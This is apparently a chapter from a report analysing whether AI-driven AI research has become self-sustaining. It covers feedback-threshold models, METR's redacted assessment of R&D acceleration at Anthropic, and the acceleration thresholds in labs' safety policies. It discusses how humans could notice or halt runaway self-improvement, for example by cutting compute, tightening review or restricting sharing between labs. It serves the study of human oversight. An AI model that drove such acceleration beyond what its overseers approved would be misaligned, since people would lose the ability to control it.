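The estimate of what actually happened covers a longer period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. When 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster, but by the end of the period Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. On these figures r × x is about 0.6, so a 10 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 6 per cent to research effort. That is not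 enough to make up for how much harder the next improvement is.

In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The table below shows why. Each row after the first changes one input and holds the rest fixed.

| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original calculation | 15% | 9% |
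| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows ninefold a year | 31% | 9% |
| AI makes staff twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on model size and on which improvements the researchers count. At the highest estimate, the loop would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew ninefold, as in the table's illustration, and efficiency still only tripled, r would be 0.5 and the threshold would double.

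The fourfold gain in productivity is very likely too high, because staff reported it themselves. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even an accurate figure for staff would overstate the gain in research effort, because AI does not add to the compute available for experiments. If compute makes up two-thirds of that effort, a fourfold gain in labour is worth only about 3 per cent per point.

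But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Programmers got little from the first coding agents and much more from later ones, so the latest points may be worth far more than 9 per cent each. If the earlier half of the points had added nothing, the loop would have crossed the threshold (last row of the table). That assumption is extreme, but the economists think the gain per point has been rising, and METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

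The 6.5-point figure is the best measured of the three inputs, but it is based on the effect of increasing compute. If an equivalent improvement in algorithms raised the score by only 4 points, the threshold would be 25 per cent.

On this evidence, the loop is somewhat more likely to be below the threshold than above it, mainly because the most generous input was self-reported by staff. The evidence does not show how far below it might be. METR's note also says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

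### What people could still control

Below the threshold, people have to keep adding researchers, compute or data to maintain the pace. Suppose that r × x stays at 0.6, β is 1 and efficiency is doubling every eight months when everyone stops adding these inputs. The next four doublings would take about 8, 11, 14 and 18 months. Progress would continue for years, but it would keep slowing. Investors and managers could therefore prevent a lasting acceleration, without switching anything off, by declining to expand.

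Above the threshold, that would not be enough. With fully automated research and p at 1.39, the same four doublings would take about 8, 6, 5 and 4 months. The people in charge would have to take something away, most obviously compute, because the AI researchers cannot work without it.

A partial cut in compute would only delay the acceleration. On the figures from the 17-month calculation, halving compute on the day of full automation would slow progress to 38 per cent of its previous pace. But compute affects only the constant in the growth equation, not the exponent, so progress would still accelerate and would return to its old pace in about two and a half years.

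*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model borrowed from the mathematics of feedback with delays. If the model's reproduction number, which works like an epidemic's, is above 1, a small improvement in AI's research ability leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If it is below 1, the effect fades. Adding compute or researchers speeds up progress but does not by itself change this number. The length of the cycle also limits how fast the effect can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an improvement can grow by at most half every six months, however much research is done in between.

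The reproduction number depends on how much of AI's work ends up in the next system. Suppose it would be 1.5 if companies used everything useful that AI produced. If 80 per cent of that work gets through testing and review, the number is 1.2. If stricter review lets only 60 per cent through, it is 0.9, and the loop is no longer self-sustaining, even if no chips are switched off. Human review would not lower the number if it was efficient enough to hold back no useful work. The compulsory wait that Amodei proposed would instead set a minimum generation time, like the three months added to Solomonoff's example.

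Burtsev also shows how a group of companies could cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. For example, two companies might learn from each other, so that each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.6 units at that company and 0.5 at the other in the next cycle. If both improve by one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next cycle and 1.21 in the one after that. Each company could still truthfully say that its own research was not self-sustaining, because without the other its gains would shrink by 40% each cycle.

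This supports the momentum view, because no single company would have started the acceleration. But people can restrict what companies share through publications, software and access to models. If the two companies stopped learning from each other, the reproduction number would fall back to 0.6. Burtsev's simulations, which use invented figures, measure how long AI takes to go from broad human-level ability to far beyond it. It takes 2.8 years when three companies share freely and 6.1 years when they mostly keep their work to themselves.

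People have more chances to intervene in the economic loop. Income from AI could pay for enough chips and data centres to accelerate progress even if software alone could not sustain it. But someone has to build the data centres, and others can oppose them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

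## What has been measured so far

Cunningham and colleagues had to judge the strength of the research loop from rough figures, including Anthropic employees' own reports of their productivity. There is better evidence for some of these quantities, such as public test scores for how fast AI is improving and company records for how much of the work it does. In autumn 2026, Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks, and METR called this access unprecedented.

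### Whether the public curves have bent

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI capability. The simplest was a straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The study fitted each curve to only the earlier data, then checked how well the curve predicted the following months.

On three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), a single straight line predicted badly. The best predictions came from two lines, one for models that reason before answering and one for all other models. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

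Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, after which every year brings the same gain. A self-sustaining acceleration would instead produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. The data don't rule this out, since several such curves predicted almost as well as the two lines.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and cannot use outside tools. Companies have not focused on training models for these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in the trend. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may have accelerated less.

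METR's time horizon is the measure people quote most often. METR times people on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is one doubling about every 4.7 months.

METR first estimated that AI models' time horizon doubled every seven months, then revised its tasks and published new figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, gives a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and about three months for those from 2025 alone. At 3.5 months per doubling, the time horizon grows more than tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time.

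The twelve-hour figure also depends on accepting a 50 per cent success rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that at an 80 per cent success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 can manage tasks of only about an hour, which put it on the existing trend or slightly below it. METR was also running out of long tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a set of 170 tasks, of which 66 take people 30 seconds or less and only seven are complex AI research tasks of eight hours or more. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

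### Faster progress without a feedback loop

A curve can steepen because a company spends more or because its researchers find a better method. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that companies sped up progress after 2024 by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and that this speedup cannot last. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent of a company's training compute, the company can increase it tenfold twice. After that, it uses all the training compute and can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicted that time horizons would return in 2026 or 2027 to doubling every seven months.

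The timing supports an explanation of this kind. The faster trend began in 2024, but Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, according to Anthropic. AI can have done little to cause a speedup that began before such tools made it useful to researchers. Progress has therefore already become two to three times as fast on one occasion without much help from a feedback loop, and a second speedup of the same size could have a similar cause.

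Claude Mythos Preview presented the same problem. It came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6 but was about six months ahead on Anthropic's own index. Todd considered several explanations. The score might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on such tests. The company might have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use. AI might have been learning general skills that help with all kinds of long tasks. Or Anthropic's researchers might have become so productive that a feedback loop had started.

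Todd found the first two explanations the most plausible. Even if AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive, progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast, far too little to explain the jump. If Anthropic had simply trained a much larger model, progress should have slowed again afterwards, because no company can make its models five times as large every two months.

### What the companies count

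Companies can also measure the share of work that AI does. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026. This figure does not measure how much faster people worked, because writing code was only part of their job.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. As with Clark's tenfold figure, some of the increase probably comes from longer programs and work that nobody would otherwise have done.

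In a 2025 METR trial, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines in their finished work when they could use AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that sharply reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have had an engineer spend four years on them.

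The rest of a researcher's job also limits the gain. Suppose coding used to take half of the time, and researchers' output is proportional to the square root of the product of useful code and other work. If useful code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The last column of the table converts researchers' output into the pace of software progress using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the formula as labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45.

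| Growth in merged code | Growth in useful code | Researchers' output | Pace of software progress, with the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 times | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

AI probably also helps with the other half of the job, which would make all these figures higher. But eight times as much code could mean anything from a slight speedup to nearly a doubling of speed.

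Anthropic has also tried to measure the quality of Claude's work. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer does not know what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another instance of Claude judged success. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked various models what to do next. The best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. The test shows that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but it can't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

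The most complete test was a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. OpenAI's September report on research acceleration describes a similar division of labour.

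### What people believe about their own speed

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are hard to trust. In a 2025 trial, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took about 20 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

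They were using the tools of early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how fast programmers work now. METR (2026) has since reported new data suggesting that more recent models do speed developers up. The trial has also become difficult to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI. If the people and tasks that AI helps most drop out, the trial will understate the benefit. The original result still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

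The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used came from a poll of 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026. The median employee estimated that Mythos Preview raised their output to about four times what it would have been without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to Todd, the respondents were likely to be those who used AI most, and Greenblatt estimated the real gain at about 1.6 times. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposed asking employees who had thought carefully about the question, and correcting for low-value tasks that they would not have done without AI.

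METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such surveys. METR (2026) found that an earlier one provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small and the questions were crude. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. In its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. Someone who builds a chart in ten minutes instead of two hours works twelve times as fast, but the team gains almost nothing if nobody needed the chart.

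### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigators worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the combined hours of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined test scores for released and unreleased models, along with records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

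METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. If scores on such an index had been rising by 10 points a year, they would now be rising by 19. The table gives the estimates as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

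| Basis of the estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes much of the faster progress that Epoch AI found. The doubling at Anthropic is in addition to that progress.

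The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration could be measurement error. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic's models now do so well on many of the tests that their scores have little room to rise.

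Data from unreleased models helped to answer Todd's question about Mythos Preview. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the later internal models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, a reading that the public models alone would allow. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

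The investigators had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People looking for an effect can choose methods that produce it, so a result deserves somewhat more trust when it surprises the people who obtained it.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic added chips and staff during both periods. Steady growth in these inputs helps explain why progress continued, but not why it sped up. METR checked the training compute records and is confident that compute does not account for the speedup. Staff growth does not seem to account for it either, since Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the human workforce as growing at about its old rate.

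METR then estimated that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, the same 80 per cent share means AI has added only about a third of the old pace.

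Outsiders can follow only the first part of this argument, in which METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI.

Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. Besides the compute used to train models, researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments, because otherwise they would have had more ideas than they could test. In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the proportional gain and compute for 45 per cent. Taking 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's view that AI's share is below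 half.

AI may still have caused the whole increase, if Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made it worth having. But an acceleration that needs extra compute for experiments is not self-sustaining, and somebody has to approve the compute. Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to slow AI progress should restrict research compute.

Cotra accepts METR's attribution and works out how productive Anthropic's researchers must have become.

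1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and the other, training compute, has not sped up. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Suppose labour and compute for experiments matter equally. If compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9 times.
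3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing. By October 2026 it might have been about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their productivity gain at about twelvefold, which Cotra considers a surprisingly close match. But the calculation assumes that researchers had no more compute for experiments than the old trend would have given them. If they had 2.5 times as much, a 2.5-fold gain in productivity would be enough for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold productivity gain is plausible, but a smaller one could also explain METR's public figures.

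### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

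METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and to describe them in general terms. It acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable.

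Readers have to trust METR's judgement for the most important conclusions. They have some reason to, since METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic before. But even full disclosure might not settle whether those conclusions are right, because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the complete report, which would at least let people outside METR and Anthropic interpret the evidence.

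### What a doubled pace implies for the threshold

METR's assessment is good evidence that AI measurably speeds up AI progress at one company. It also gives reason for caution about stronger claims, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions without human help to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

Nobody has observed whether the acceleration would continue without more people or chips, because Anthropic kept adding both. METR also compared average speeds in two periods and found that the second was faster, but the comparison doesn't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of that period.

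A doubled pace is consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who put the feedback at about 0.6, below the threshold of 1. If new staff and chips would by themselves raise algorithmic efficiency by 10 per cent, then with feedback of 0.6 the better algorithms add enough research effort for another 6 per cent, which leads to another 3.6 per cent, and so on. The total approaches 25 per cent. A loop below the threshold can therefore make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as they would without AI, which is about the speed Cotra thinks is needed to double overall progress.

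The speed of the change counts somewhat against this reading, because the extra progress takes time to build up. If efficiency was tripling each year beforehand and r and β are both 1, algorithmic progress takes about 20 months to double after feedback of 0.6 begins. Claude Code appeared in February 2025, and Anthropic's overall pace in the year from October 2025 already averaged about twice the old one. Either the feedback is stronger than 0.6, or something other than AI helped, as METR believes happened in late 2025.

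A tenfold gain in staff productivity would also change the calculation, depending on how much the models had improved. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold at a 15 per cent gain in research effort for each ECI point. If Anthropic's staff went from four to ten times their original productivity while its models gained fewer than six or seven points, research effort would rise by more than 15 per cent per point. If the models gained ten points, it would rise by just under 10 per cent per point. Both figures count only labour, and would be lower if a shortage of compute for experiments slowed the researchers.

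METR's findings therefore make it more likely than the earlier estimate suggested that the loop at Anthropic is close to or past the threshold, but they do not show that it has crossed. To repeat the calculation with better figures, outsiders would need to know how fast algorithms have improved and how much research effort has grown, and Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but readers cannot see the details behind that finding either.

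## Whether the start would be noticed in time for a decision

If the research loop at Anthropic had become self-sustaining in the autumn of 2026, the company's staff might not have known for months. People can't choose or refuse to start something they don't recognise, so an unnoticed start would fit the momentum view even if a few people could easily have prevented it. But people can decide in advance what to do when a particular sign appears. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written down such signs, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its signs had appeared.

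### A start with no sharp edge

In spring 2026 Todd judged it "too early to tell" whether an acceleration had begun at Anthropic. METR later saw the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If that is right, the acceleration had begun about six months before Todd wrote.

Some delay is unavoidable, because nobody can measure the speed of progress at a single moment. Suppose a company's pace has been steady for years and then starts to double every twelve months. After a year, the company is progressing twice as fast as before, but evaluators who look back over that year will find an average of only 1.4 times the old pace. Their one-year average will take almost six more months to reach twice the old pace, and by then the true pace will be about 2.8 times the old one. In that time, the company will have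 made more than a year of progress at the old pace.

Evaluators could look back over three months instead of twelve, but a company finishes only a few models in that time, so one unusually good or bad model would distort the result.

The tests are also becoming less useful. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Because models are reaching the top of one test after another, the evidence is likely to be least reliable during the periods of fastest progress.

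### What 25 researchers expected

Outsiders have the further problem that companies use their best research systems before anyone else sees them. Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers whether companies would go further and keep such systems to themselves (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

They held the interviews in August and September 2025, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They had invited 182 people, whom they found through publications, conference workshops, recommendations and personal contacts. Eleven of those who accepted worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profit organisations. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified each person's position on the main questions. People who already worry about automated AI research are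 more likely to accept such an invitation, so the number who held each position is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think, and the interviewees' reasons are more useful.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although doubts about explosive growth, based on technical limits, came up in 16 interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Incentives may explain part of the difference. Academics said their culture rewards scepticism, and the more sceptical participants pointed out that companies need to impress investors.

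One company researcher objected to treating self-improvement as "something that's not happening today, but one day somebody will try it". The researcher expected a much more gradual change, which would make the start harder to notice.

Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about secrecy, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. But according to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. These figures are inconsistent, because even adding the six with mixed views to the ten who expected secrecy gives only 16.

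The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a released model would help competitors. Ten people also mentioned that a company's computing power is limited, so chips used to serve customers cannot be used for research. One estimated that $100,000 of compute might do $1 million worth of a researcher's work. But ten people thought financial pressure would force companies to release their models. A start-up founder said that laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it.

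Both groups were partly right about 2026, because companies sold very capable models and used stronger ones internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR learned when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. That date is more informative than a release date, because it shows when a model could start helping to build its successor.

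### How long a law takes

Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare before an intelligence explosion, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking. They warn that once it begins, "the window for action may close."

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI, in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months later. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of the full automation of AI research. If a legislature started work on the day that happened and moved as fast as New York's, its law could take effect when progress was already that fast. By then, the law's definitions might describe systems that companies had long since stopped using.

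A government could avoid most of this delay by passing the law early and specifying what would bring it into force. That would have to be a sign that appears early enough and that somebody is required to report. Companies have experimented with such signs for longer than governments have, and Anthropic's is the best documented.

### What Anthropic's threshold means

In October 2024, Anthropic added to its safety policy a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025, it split this threshold into two, one for AI that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

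Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old version required the company to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains two ways to meet the threshold:

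- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double speed. The comparison is with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest such pace it has seen over at least three generations of models. AI must plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

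A footnote illustrates how much faster algorithms must improve to double the speed of overall progress. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. This is close to Cotra's estimate that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed.

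In July Anthropic also decided that AI would not meet the threshold just by keeping progress from slowing, a case the earlier wording had left open. Suppose easy discoveries are running out and progress would fall to half its old pace without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Excluding this case is reasonable because Anthropic intends the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". But it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

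### When the company would stop

Once its models meet the threshold, Anthropic plans to do more ambitious security research and keep complete records of its important AI development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble. It also plans to test Claude's behavior systematically and to get at least one outside review of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

The policy includes much stronger recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own.

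Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model that meets the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic would then wait until it could make a strong case for safety or had lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic cannot yet match them.

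If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic has not promised to delay, although it says that it would strongly consider pausing. This is when the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts that developers will take the fewest precautions. The threshold therefore requires the company to stop when it has the least to lose by stopping, but lets it continue when competition is most dangerous. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. That may be right, but it means that the threshold commits Anthropic to noticing an acceleration, not to refusing one.

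### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was less confident in that rating than before, because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

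The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

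METR had a point. If the best estimate is 1.97, with a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, there is a 46 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance somewhat. But the public version's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests a clearer margin below 2 than the estimate supported.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR described as an early warning. In its review of the previous Risk Report, from February, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and had recommended indicators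 that would give earlier notice.

METR's verdict came 113 days after the date it concerned. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace throughout those 113 days, it made as much progress as it previously would have in about seven and a half months. METR had unusually good access, so most outside reviewers would probably take longer.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's own statements were changing. According to Mowshowitz, its late-September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. In the first week of November, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

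Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and said in the accompanying safety report that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment to the prospectus the next day, Anthropic said it had now determined that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

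The words "observe or expect" in the policy made this possible, and they are probably its best feature. If Anthropic had waited for a twelve-month average to reach 2, it might have announced the acceleration half a year late. An expectation gives earlier warning but is harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on unreleased models and internal forecasts.

### What changed afterwards

The announcement did not require Anthropic to slow down. The policy calls for an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic had just said that its newest released model had not crossed it. In any case, METR had already reviewed the relevant section of the August report.

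By early December, Anthropic was applying a 14-day wait to its own use of new models in development, although its policy did not require one. Amodei had also proposed a much longer compulsory wait for the whole industry. Both steps suggest restraint, but the longer wait still depended on legislation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company's central business plan is to complete the loop of self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If Anthropic needs to pass a self-improvement threshold to stay in business, that threshold can hardly work as a stopping point.

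### Other companies' thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable thresholds, but they measure different things. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Acceleration that counts | Automation that counts | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
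| Anthropic | Twice the best earlier pace, observed or expected | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers | More monitoring, security and outside review, with a delay only in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | An AI research scientist better than any human one | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
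| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates, with no figure given | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety review that also covers large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's threshold has the most serious consequence and is the hardest to reach. If a company's pace of progress doubled every year, it would be twice as fast after 12 months and five times as fast after about 28. The company could announce a dramatic acceleration under Anthropic's definition about 16 months before it had to stop under OpenAI's. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for several months, which makes a false alarm less likely but leaves people less time to act.

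OpenAI's framework also has a lower level, which a model reaches when it helps each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. That level requires stronger security but not a halt. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so competition weakens its promise as well.

Google DeepMind gives no figure, so it can use judgement, which is sensible when measurements are poor. But an outsider could not do for Google DeepMind what Cotra did for Anthropic, because nobody can compare an estimate of 1.9 with the word "substantially".

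### Signs a government could ask for

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and independent auditors. They group these indicators by purpose.

- To judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, officials would need to know how far research is held back by compute, data, slow processes and tasks that are hard to automate. They would also need to know how much companies spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers, because these figures help to estimate r.
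- To detect its onset, they would need the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of progress, including gains in algorithmic efficiency.
- To judge whether people are still in control, they would need to know how companies decide to use research systems more widely, who oversees those systems, which important decisions they influence, and what has gone wrong.

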